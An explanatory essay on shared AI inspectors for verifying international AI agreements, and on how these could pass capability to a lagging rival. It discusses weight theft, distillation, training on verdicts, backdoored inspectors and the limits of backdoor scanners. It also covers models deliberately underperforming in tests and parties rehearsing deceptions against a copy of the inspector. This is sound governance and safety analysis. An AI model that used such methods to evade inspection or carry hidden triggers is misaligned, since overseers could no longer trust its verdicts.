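# Capability transfer to the less advanced rival through a shared AI inspector

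## What a shared AI inspector is and what it could pass on

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that rival states or companies both accept to check whether each is keeping an agreement between them. It would examine a party's models, its training code and the work going on in its data centres, and report whether they comply with the agreed rules. No such inspector is in use. Researchers have sketched several since 2024, and a US president has called for something similar to police the ban on biological weapons. Most of the thinking so far concerns how to get a judgment out of a facility without also revealing its secrets. A further difficulty is that the inspector must itself be a capable AI system, and capable AI is what the two sides are competing over.

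Suppose two states agree not to deploy a new model widely until tests have measured how much it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses a rule like this as an example. One state, the leading party, has the more capable AI systems. The other, the lagging party, is perhaps a year behind. When the leading party finishes a model, the lagging party will want to know that the tests took place, used the real model and had an acceptable result. Trying out the public product will not settle this because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and doctor the answers, the worst uses may never be public, and a model's behaviour does not reveal its whole training history.

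So the checker has to go inside, where it could see what the leading party most wants to keep to itself, including its training methods and its models' weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run, study and retrain it. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as the core property of an AI company. They think states could declare the locations of their data centres more easily than these, since the United States and the Soviet Union managed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Knowing where a missile base is does not help a rival build a missile, but a rival that copies a model's weights can use the model as well as its owner can.

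In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and treat it as the central political problem for some of the agreements they study. Each audit has an inspected party, whose systems the inspector is checking, and a verifying party, which asks the questions and receives the answers. Harack and colleagues call much the same roles Prover and Verifier, and note that a state may have to play both, proving its own compliance while it checks its rival's. They also discuss agreements under which one state deliberately gives AI knowledge to another. The worry with a shared inspector is gains that nobody agreed to. Transfer here means any gain in AI capability or know-how that the lagging party gets from the inspection arrangement and would not otherwise have had at that time.

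### Software, people or an AI

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the tests. One is fixed software, with every step of the analysis written in advance. Both sides can read the program line by line before it runs, and it contains no general ability worth stealing. But the programmers must foresee everything, including the tricks of a party that means to cheat. Rules on how the inspected party formats its data could help. Baker and colleagues wrote their technical appendices around fixed tests, cautiously assuming that human and AI auditors might both be unavailable.

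A human auditor can notice a strange result, form a suspicion and design a new test for it. But to do this the auditor has to see intermediate results, which may contain what the inspected party is trying to protect. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options, from telling auditors only yes or no about compliance to letting them see as much intermediate material as they like. In between, the parties can agree on a fixed amount. They might even physically isolate volunteer auditors, who would otherwise leave with whatever they had learned.

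AI auditors would also design new tests based on what they had just found. They would be agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The main reason for proposing an AI is that its operators could wipe its memory afterwards, which nobody can do to a person.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to serve as such auditors, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them. Agents have become much more capable since, which weakens the doubt about capability more than the doubt about reliability. An auditor's opponent may have every reason to mislead it, and an agent's good performance on long tasks in friendly conditions is weak evidence of how it would perform against such an opponent.

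Wiping the memory also doesn't help if something leaked before the wipe. The usual way to prevent such leaks is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a computer that shields data from the machine's owner and can prove which program it runs. Baker and colleagues describe a version called Confidential Computing, which chip designers including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced. Each party can study a program's code beforehand, and it encrypts its data so that only that program, running on particular hardware, can access it. The hardware runs the program without exposing the data, and a digital signature confirms that the results came from the approved program. The developer cannot see the questions and prepare for them, and the verifying party sees only the output, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The program can also enforce limits,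 for example by letting the tests run a model but not read its individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the method with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

An enclave can sit within a larger protected site. One scheme from Harack and colleagues combines purpose-built checking hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, where private computations can run. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible.

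### The main proposals

The most specific plan for an AI in this role is the "evaluations bot" that Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey written with the United States and China in mind. In their view, a serious evaluation may need evaluators to vary their prompts, retrain the model a little and repeat experiments with direct access to the weights, partly because a model can underperform on purpose in a test. A government will find it hard to trust a foreign state's employees with that much access. The two countries would therefore design an AI system together and let it probe each other's models in a data centre that both trust, and only a non-sensitive result would leave the data centre.

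Joint design is meant to reassure both countries that the bot is good enough for the task and has no backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in it) that would leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart caution that a model capable enough for some of this work may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its rules. Jailbreaks are a serious concern in an audit because the inspected party controls much of the material that goes into the inspector. Scher and Thiergart rated feasibility as medium for the wider class of AI systems that work on sensitive data and release only a harmless result, and guessed that development would take one to four years.

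The starting point for the inspector's design is left open. Two governments are unlikely to build a capable model from scratch for this purpose alone. They would probably adapt an existing one, and whose model they adapted would matter a good deal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their case for an AI inspector on military strategy. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that bids for dominance. A state that makes such threats needs to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers. The AI inspector would analyse code and commands on site, then issue a confidential report or a compliance verdict that might reveal only whether the facility is creating new destabilising models. A yes or no is a single bit, the smallest unit of information. More generally, a verdict is an inspector's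 answer restricted to a few fixed values, such as true, false or unsure. They think people could not do this job as easily because they might pick up secrets or leak them.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and they do not say who would supply the model. This omission is awkward because they also hold that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capability. A state that reasons this way would be wary of letting a rival's system read its code, and just as wary of lending the rival a better system than the rival could build.

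The call with the most political backing concerns biology. In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), on September 23, President Donald Trump promised that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The treaty has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The United States refused to support a verification proposal in 2001, after years of negotiation, so Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reads the speech as a real shift in tone.

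The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, noted that Trump gave no details, and Fluegel found no further action by early December 2025. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI and bioweapons when they met in September 2026. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* says it is still undecided who would operate and oversee the system, and that some governments are likely to resist control by one country or reliance on a single company's system.

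The same article recommends that AI should only support human analysts. States are unlikely to accept unexplained judgments of their compliance, so the system should give its reasons and leave time for a reply. This conflicts with the single-bit verdict. A bare "no" protects the inspected party's secrets, but an accused state cannot rebut it without knowing the reasons, and each reason the inspector gives discloses more about the site. An inspector that stayed outside and used only public material would avoid this problem but would have very little to examine. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 74 of the 113 states that filed voluntary reports under the treaty kept them restricted.

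Fluegel also suggests that the United States could spread American AI tools to poorer members of the treaty, for biomedical science and help with their reports. The treaty already asks its members to cooperate like this, and exporting American technology might appeal to Trump. Capability transfer makes this proposal more attractive, but it would be a drawback between AI rivals.

### Who could supply the model

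None of these authors compares the four possible suppliers of the model, which are the leading party, the lagging party, the two jointly, and whoever has already made a suitable model public. Supplying the model is separate from running the audit. Baker and colleagues discuss whether the verifier should be the rival state or a third party, which the inspected party may find easier to trust, but a third party would also need a supplier for its AI.

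The comparison depends on the inspector level, which is the inspector's capability measured on the same scale as the systems it audits. The common level is that of the best model both parties can already obtain, such as one with published weights that anyone may download. Each side will also have a floor, the lowest inspector level that makes an audit worth having, and a ceiling, the highest inspector level it will accept.

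The leading party could supply the strongest inspector, which would have the best chance of understanding that party's newest systems. The lagging party would then have to rely on its rival's product to catch that rival cheating. It would suspect that the inspector had hidden instructions to overlook certain things, and would ask to examine the model's internals before trusting it. The leading party would worry too, because under a mutual agreement the inspector audits both sides and must at some point work on the lagging party's systems, possibly on the lagging party's premises.

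If the lagging party supplies the model, it gains nothing from the inspector's own abilities, because it built the model. But the inspector would be weaker than the models it had to examine, and might miss a concealed ability or a violation hidden in unfamiliar code. The leading party would also fear that its rival had trained the inspector to leak secrets through the wording or timing of its reports.

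Joint supply, as in the evaluations bot, protects best against hidden instructions because engineers from both sides see the work. The inspector's strength depends on whether the leading party contributes its best methods, which the lagging party's engineers would then learn. If the leading party withholds them, the inspector may be little better than a model both sides could have downloaded, despite the considerable effort they put into building it.

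Using a model that is already public as the inspector gives neither side any capability it could not already get, because both can study the model for as long as they like. The two sides would still need to search it for planted behaviour, since its developer may be a company from one of the two countries. The main weakness is that the leading side's unpublished systems may be well ahead of any public model. Whether a public model is good enough depends on the size of that gap and on how hard the particular rule is to check.

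### What could pass to the lagging party

Most directly, the inspector could pass on its own capability. The lagging party might obtain the weights by stealing them from hardware within its reach or by insisting on examining a copy. Or it might train its own model on the inspector's answers, a technique called distillation. An inspector at or below the level both parties have already reached would add nothing to the lagging party's capability in these ways. If the inspector is above that level, the lagging party can gain at most the difference between the inspector and its own best system. The gain lasts only until it would have reached the inspector's level by itself, so the transfer's importance depends on how much time it saves.

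Even a weak inspector could cause a different kind of loss by leaking the leading party's secrets. It has access to weights, training code and data so that the verifying party doesn't need to see them, and information about them can escape only through the inspector's output or a fault in the enclave. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a query budget, which caps the number of questions in one audit, also limits how much the verdicts can reveal. A hundred verdicts carry at most 100 bits, which is far too little to copy the weights of a large model. But some valuable secrets are short enough to leak this way. For example, a single bit can reveal which of two training methods the leader uses.

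Building or running the inspector could also pass on know-how. Scher and Thiergart regard the science of evaluation as immature, and they list drawing out everything a model can do as one of its unsolved problems. An engineer who spends a year on a joint inspector would learn how the other side does this, including which tests it trusts and which it has given up on, and could use much of that at home to get more out of domestic models. This could happen even if no enclave fails and the operators wipe the inspector's memory after each audit, because the engineers who built it will remember what they learned.

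## Why each side wants to examine the inspector, and what that gives away

The lagging party has good reasons to ask openly for the inspector's weights, so it may not need to steal them. Any party that did not build the inspector would worry that the inspector might spy in its data centres or have hidden instructions to overlook the rival's violations.

Ordinary software checks would not settle either worry. Companies already scan the files that come with a model for malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model with a backdoor has learned during training to do a specific thing when its input contains a trigger phrase, and otherwise behaves normally. An inspector with a backdoor might give correct verdicts for years and then pass a forbidden project because one of the project's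 files contained the trigger.

### What an examiner would ask for

An examiner would first ask for the model's weights, so that it could run the inspector on as many test cases as it liked, watch the model's internal activity and compare the model with related ones. It would also want the code around the model, which controls what the inspector can read and send out. Finally, it would ask for the training record, meaning the training data, the training program and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training.

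Baker and colleagues describe checking such a record by picking neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeating the training between them and seeing whether the result roughly matches. They propose this for an inspected party's models, but it could also work on the inspector. A dishonest builder might still forge a record that passes, so Baker and colleagues would add constraints, such as a verifiably random order for the training data, which defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully chosen order. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these constraints. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Developers train many AI agents this way, so the check might work poorly for an inspector.

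The weights alone would let the lagging party run and retrain the inspector, but the code and the training record could help it more in the long run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A developer can keep weights in one place and guard them, but these insights are scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND counts 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. A complete training record would spare the attacker much of the work of collecting them.

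Offering an older model as the inspector would not fully protect the leading party. If the model were a year behind the leading party's best, its weights might add little to what the lagging party already had. But the record of how the leading party made it would probably describe some methods still in use, which the lagging party could apply to a larger model of its own.

### Knowing the inspector makes it easier to fool

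Examination also makes the audit less reliable. In the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the inspected party may be a powerful state. It would know the inspector's training process and probably its weights, because it would hardly have agreed to the inspection without them. It also controls the data that the inspector will see. It could therefore test deceptions privately on its own copy of the inspector, and use one only after it had worked repeatedly. If it then passed the real audit, nobody else would learn of the deception.

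A similar problem affects the rest of the checking equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a plan for two hostile states to check what each other's data centres are computing. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could practise on a replica of the whole system, but thinks that several independent layers of checking would still make cheating hard, because a secret cheater would have to get past all of them every time. He lists whether AI inspectors can withstand deliberate deception as an open research question, but thinks an inspector would be adequate if it detected violations often enough to deter them and raised few false alarms.

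It can help if the inspected party has to commit to its records before the inspector exists. In Cankaya's plan, the inspected party's data centre continually produces hashes of its network traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The verifying party stores the hashes and can demand the matching records at any later time for an audit, perhaps with much newer software. A cheat would then have to fool inspectors that do not exist yet. It could insist on examining each new inspector before letting it run, but by then it could no longer change the records without being detected. Late audits suit some rules better than others, because discovering after two years that a state had secretly trained a dangerous model might be too late to prevent the harm.

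Another partial answer is to keep part of the system secret. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details of a checking system to public scrutiny while keeping others confidential, and Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure" with "secret test content" among their best practices. For an AI inspector, this could mean sharing the weights but not the questions. The inspected party would then know how the inspector tends to respond, but could not be sure what the verifying party would ask it to look for.

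### What a search for backdoors can establish

Random testing cannot reliably show that a model is clean. If a search could do so, a single thorough examination might justify these drawbacks. Cankaya gives the standard formula for sampling: if a fraction p of items is faulty, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 300 checks without a fault, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the items are faulty. Sampling works well for detecting cheating spread among a data centre's ordinary tasks, but whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that will almost never appear in a random test.

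More targeted methods look for traces that the trigger leaves in the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files and works without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner runs the model under 510 settings to make it reproduce pieces of its training data, and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then tests whether any fragment affects the model as a trigger would, for instance by making its output unusually predictable.

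The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading system. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that their method offers no formal guarantee, mainly addresses fixed triggers, and might miss a backdoor trained to respond only to its exact trigger. An inspector would probably be a harder case, because the scanner recognises a backdoor by a marked change in the output, and a corrupt inspector might only have to answer "compliant", as an honest one would in most audits.

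*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and uses several clean variants to learn which changes are normal. It then ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by how unusually the changes respond to it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. But the method failed on all eight models that Khilar trained to evade it, and their backdoors still worked perfectly. It also requires a trusted original, which the other side won't have if the inspector is built from one side's own model.

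Khilar's review of earlier work gives further reasons for caution. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, concluded that analysing weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Mathematical proofs also show that a builder of certain kinds of neural network can plant a backdoor that nobody could detect, even with the full weights and unlimited computing power. These proofs assume that the builder constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors installed by training on doctored data could be detected with the same access and computing power, because anything training can install this way can also be reconstructed from the weights.

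If Kaneko is right, the training record is especially valuable to an examiner, because proof that the weights came from ordinary training would rule out directly constructed backdoors, the kind that may be impossible to find. But the evidence that would reassure the examiner most also reveals the most about how the supplier builds its models. The examiner gets the full value of the weights and the record at once, while the supplier gets only a statement that the methods known today found nothing.

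### Who would examine whom

The risk of capability transfer depends on who supplies the model. If the leading party does, the lagging party must examine it and gains the most by doing so. The lagging party can ask for a very thorough examination in good faith, because it has real grounds to fear a backdoor. The leading party cannot easily tell whether a request for more checkpoints comes from honest suspicion or from an interest in the training methods, and both motives may be present.

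When the lagging party supplies the inspector, the leading party fears a backdoor and examines it. The leading party may learn how far its rival has come and perhaps pick up a useful technique, but this is not transfer in the sense used here. The other disadvantage falls on the lagging party, because its rival now has the inspector's weights and stronger AI systems to search them for weaknesses. That would further weaken an inspector already less capable than the models it has to examine.

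If the two sides build the inspector together, both have the weights and the record from the start, so capability transfers during construction. Joint work reduces the fear of a backdoor but does not remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of doctored examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. A small part of the data one side contributes could therefore be enough to plant one, so the other side would have to check all of it.

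Both sides can examine a public model at home, but both may fear a backdoor, because an outsider could have planted one by putting doctored documents on the web for the developer to collect. If the developer is based in one side's country, the other side has more to fear. Developers who release weights often keep their training data private, so the two sides may be unable to inspect it without the developer's consent. A public model is also the easiest to practise against, since a cheat can have its weights long before anybody signs an agreement. The two governments could secretly retrain the model together to make such practice less useful, but both would then know the changes.

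### Where the inspector runs

Even if nobody received a copy to examine, the inspector could be stolen from wherever it runs, and the danger is greatest on the lagging party's premises. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines five levels of security for weights. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, says the report identifies 38 kinds of attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. A successor, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the highest level, which could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) argues that competition discourages American companies from spending enough on security, and that the leading companies' public commitments fall short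 of this level.

These works are mainly about developers guarding weights in facilities they control. On the lagging party's premises, the most likely thief would control the building, the power supply and the road to the gate. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of sensitive sites. The verifying party would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner area. The inspected party would control the area around it, where it could block radio signals and search people leaving. This arrangement is meant mainly to keep the inspected party's secrets in, but it would also protect the inspector as long as its supplier's staff held the inner area.

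A host government could still seize the computers by force. Cankaya relies on the idea that a party will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This is persuasive for a violation that has to stay secret for months, but less so for stolen weights, because a thief can keep using them after the agreement has collapsed. The more capable the inspector is than the lagging party's best model, the more tempting a single open theft becomes.

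A strong inspector also needs advanced chips. If the lagging party has too few, the leading party would have to bring some, export rules permitting, and the host might want to keep them. Cankaya thinks the auditing equipment at a site could be as small as three server racks, because it examines only a random sample of the records. An AI inspector that pursued long investigations might need more. The lagging party could also run a stolen inspector on chips its rival did not know about. A reader of the forum version of Cankaya's plan, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the two sides would still need a chip-tracking method they both trust, since a state might build secret data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of his plan because he saw it as more a political problem than a technical one.

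He also doubts that the two sides could agree on a chip to run the inspector. He thinks a state should keep distrusting any processor it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing how it treats the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout, and this is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Cankaya does not expect states to trust commercial enclaves either, since the vendor would have to withstand both foreign governments and its own.

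Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about shared devices. The two sides could use simple, open designs, watch each other's factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. They say this would be challenging, and harder for powerful analysis chips than for simple sensors. An AI inspector needs the powerful chips. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing hardware may not be secure enough for checking an international agreement.

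Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers instead of a common chip. The sets, trusted respectively by the inspected party, the verifying party and a third party, would sit in the inspected party's data centre and receive the same data through optical splitters. These splitters are pieces of fused glass fibre, simple enough for both sides to check under a microscope. The computers would do the same work separately and release a result only if their results matched.

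This protects the inspected party's data well, but it could make the inspector easier to steal. Each computer would need a copy of the weights to run the same AI inspector. In an audit of the lagging party, one copy would be on computers that party had chosen and trusted, in its own building. Each side could instead run its own inspector rather than a shared one, and compare only the verdicts. Neither would then have to examine or share a model, but two different models would sometimes disagree on difficult cases, and the lagging party's would be worse at inspection.

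The inspected party's data and the inspector's weights are best protected in different places. Cankaya would prefer to keep the audit at the inspected party's own site, so that nothing sensitive leaves, even in encrypted form. The weights would be safest at a single site outside the lagging party's territory, but the data would then have to travel.

### Examining without handing over a copy

The examination could also take place at a neutral site. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre that both sides have verified. The lagging party's experts could go there, test the inspector for some weeks and leave without the weights. They would probably want to use their own computers, for the reasons that Cankaya gives, and would have to leave them behind. This would make the weights much harder to steal, but it would do less to protect the training record, since the visitors would remember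 what they had read. A program could repeat random parts of the training and report only whether the results matched. That would show that the record was genuine but not that the data was harmless, so someone would still have to read the data.

The visitors would also need to know that the model they examined is the one that later carries out the audits. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem for data centres that both sides trust, where it may be hard to ensure that the right model is being evaluated. For the inspector, the supplier could publish a hash of the weights before the examination, and both sides could check it again before each audit. This would prevent the supplier from showing a clean model and installing another, but it would not show that the first model was clean. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly distinguishes what digital signatures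 and records of a model's origin can establish from what an audit of its behaviour can. A fixed model also becomes outdated and gives a cheat more time to practise, while every new version would need another examination.

The parties could encrypt the inspector's weights and split the key so that neither could decrypt them alone. This would protect the weights in transport and storage. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the inspector, and anyone who can read the computer's memory while they are decrypted can copy them. Harack and colleagues consider ways to tie an encrypted model to one device, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. The protection would then depend on that device, so the parties would again need hardware that both trusted.

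Random choice works well for physical equipment. If a supplier tampers with one of ten devices, the other side can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart, so the bad device has only a one in ten chance of going into service. But copies of a model are identical, as comparing their hashes would confirm, so a backdoor in one is in all of them. Examining one copy and using another would protect against a swap, but the published hash already does that, and the examination would still give away the weights.

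The method would be more useful if the supplier trained several different inspectors. The other side could choose one at random to study in full and another to carry out the audits, and the second would remain secret. If there were two inspectors and one had a backdoor, the other side would have an even chance of studying the bad one. Practice would also be less effective, because the inspected party would not have the weights of the inspector it faced. But the supplier would have to pay for more training, and inspectors from the same developer may share weaknesses. The other side would also gain a model about as capable as the one in use, so the leading party could offer this only at a capability level it was willing to give away.

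## Learning from the inspector's answers

A lagging party can learn from the inspector's answers even without access to its weights. When the inspector audits the lagging party, it reads that party's code, training records and model outputs, most of which the party chooses. If the party's engineers were stuck on a problem with a program, they could run it in the data centre due for audit and see the inspector's assessment.

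When the lagging party is inspected, it would also need to see the answers, which go first to its rival, the verifying party. But it would probably insist on seeing any finding against it, with reasons, so that it could reply. When the roles reverse, the lagging party writes the questions and receives all the answers, although the inspected material then belongs to the leading party. The most answers might come before the first audit, because each side will want to test the inspector, and experts who did so for weeks at a neutral site could ask far more questions than any audit would contain.

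### Training on written answers

The best-known way to use the answers is distillation. For each token in a saved answer, training makes the student model more likely to produce the token that the stronger model produced. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful because the student learns the steps as well as the result.

The most detailed accounts of recent cases come from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described larger campaigns.

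| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Uses that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Training Qwen models on Claude's reasoning; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answering its own customers with Claude; training on saved exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answering some customers with Claude; extracting its reasoning |
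| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning up extracted reasoning; judging model outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying users' sessions to make training data; judging answers |

Others have made similar accusations with less detail. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They also said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

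China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations. In its first reply, about Kimi K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, as summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures. Moonshot had not responded to a July accusation from the White House when Park (2026) wrote about it in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*.

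Anthropic can count exchanges in its own logs, so its totals are more reliable than its account of what the companies did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips. None of the accusers gives a figure for how much the accused companies' models improved. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not publish the size of the gain. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer to much shorter development times and lower costs, but they don't give numbers either.

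Open experiments give a better idea of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with eight billion parameters on 400,000 problems with answers written by a model four times as large. The smaller model then scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. Its score rose with the logarithm of the number of answers, so each further point required more answers than the last. The company estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about two million answers.

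### Verdicts as a training signal

If the inspector gives only verdicts, the lagging party cannot copy its writing but can use it as a grader. The lagging party's model makes many attempts at a task, and the lagging party trains it on the ones the inspector approves. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts, by making the model less likely to produce them.

Developers already do this with automatic checks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives examples such as running tests on a program and comparing a maths answer with the known solution. A lagging party doesn't need an inspector for these tasks. The inspector's verdicts would be more useful on questions nobody can write a simple check for, such as whether a research plan is sound. Chinese developers seem to have wanted this kind of grading from Claude. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek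 had set Claude grading tasks that made it "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Later, according to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data.

Most compliance verdicts would be poor feedback for training a model. For example, a developer can't learn how well a model reasons from a verdict that its training run stayed below a limit on computing power. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception. To decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the inspector has to judge whether the model's attempts would work. A developer who wanted the model to have that ability could train it on the attempts that the inspector judged workable. In such tests, the inspected party should therefore see only an overall result, not a verdict on each attempt.

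A verdict teaches less than a written answer because it contains much less information. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the information a model gets from a written answer grows with the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning supplies a roughly constant amount per attempt, regardless of its length. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student model that wrongly answers "21" to a maths problem. The model learns from the grade to avoid that attempt, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake.

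A true-or-false verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If the inspector approves a share p of the attempts, each verdict carries on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is one bit when half the attempts succeed, 0.47 bits when one in ten does, and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. A weak model will fail at most hard tasks, so it gets the least information per verdict on the tasks where it needs to improve.

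Training only on approved attempts is subject to the same limit. An approved attempt may be as long as a written answer, but the student wrote it, so the approval is the only new information. The essay *sft v rl* (2025) also concludes that filtering a model's own attempts yields a constant amount of information per attempt.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, directly compared training on worked answers with reinforcement learning. Models diagnosed artificial cases of AI training runs that had gone wrong, and a program graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1. A small model initially averaged 0.31 on the harder cases. Training on 1,200 worked answers raised its average to 0.83. Reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, raised it only to 0.325 after 7,680 graded attempts (60 steps of 16 problems, with eight attempts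 at each problem).

They also tried reinforcement learning after training on the worked answers, but found no gain distinguishable from chance on the harder cases. The method learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same problem, but by then the model was mostly making the same mistakes every time. On 95 of the 160 harder problems it had not mastered, its three test attempts all received the same score.

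The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of written answers, because the answers were perfect, the model had only three billion parameters and the reinforcement learning was short. On the other hand, the grader gave partial credit, so each grade could carry more information than a true-or-false verdict.

One can also object to counting bits at all. Developers get better results from reinforcement learning than from repeatedly training a model on its own successful attempts, even though the second method gives the model something to learn from at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents this as evidence against the usual view. Part of the answer is that the model wrote those attempts itself, so neither method gets much new information from each one. But reinforcement learning still works better, so the number of bits cannot be all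 that matters.

Verdicts can also produce large gains when there are enough of them. Alibaba's Qwen team, whose results Thinking Machines Lab cites, used reinforcement learning to raise a distilled model's score on AIME'24 from 55% to 67.6%. Written answers can even do harm. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared training on grades from a 20-billion-parameter judge with training on answers written by a 120-billion-parameter model. The written answers made the student worse at maths, perhaps because training on a narrow set of examples can overwrite earlier skills.

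A model can learn much more from detailed grades than from a single verdict. Thinking Machines Lab graded every token of a student model's own attempts, using the probability a stronger model gave that token. This raised the student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 problems. The company estimated that continuing to train on written answers would have taken another 1.6 million problems to get there. An inspector would have no reason to reveal its token probabilities, but a report that scored every line of a program would have some of the same effect, even if each score were only true or false.

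### Diagnosis of the lagging party's own systems

The lagging party's engineers could also use the inspector's findings without training anything on them. Suppose the agreement limits how much computing power may go into one model. The inspector would compare the capacity of the chips with the work done by the declared training run, and a large gap might mean that the party was training a second model in secret. If the cause was instead badly arranged code that left the chips idle half the time, the inspector would have to establish this to clear the party. The engineers could then fix the code and get almost twice as much training from the same chips, which would matter a great deal to a party short of them.

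AI companies already use strong models for similar work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its infrastructure for building models, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic did not measure how much this helped.

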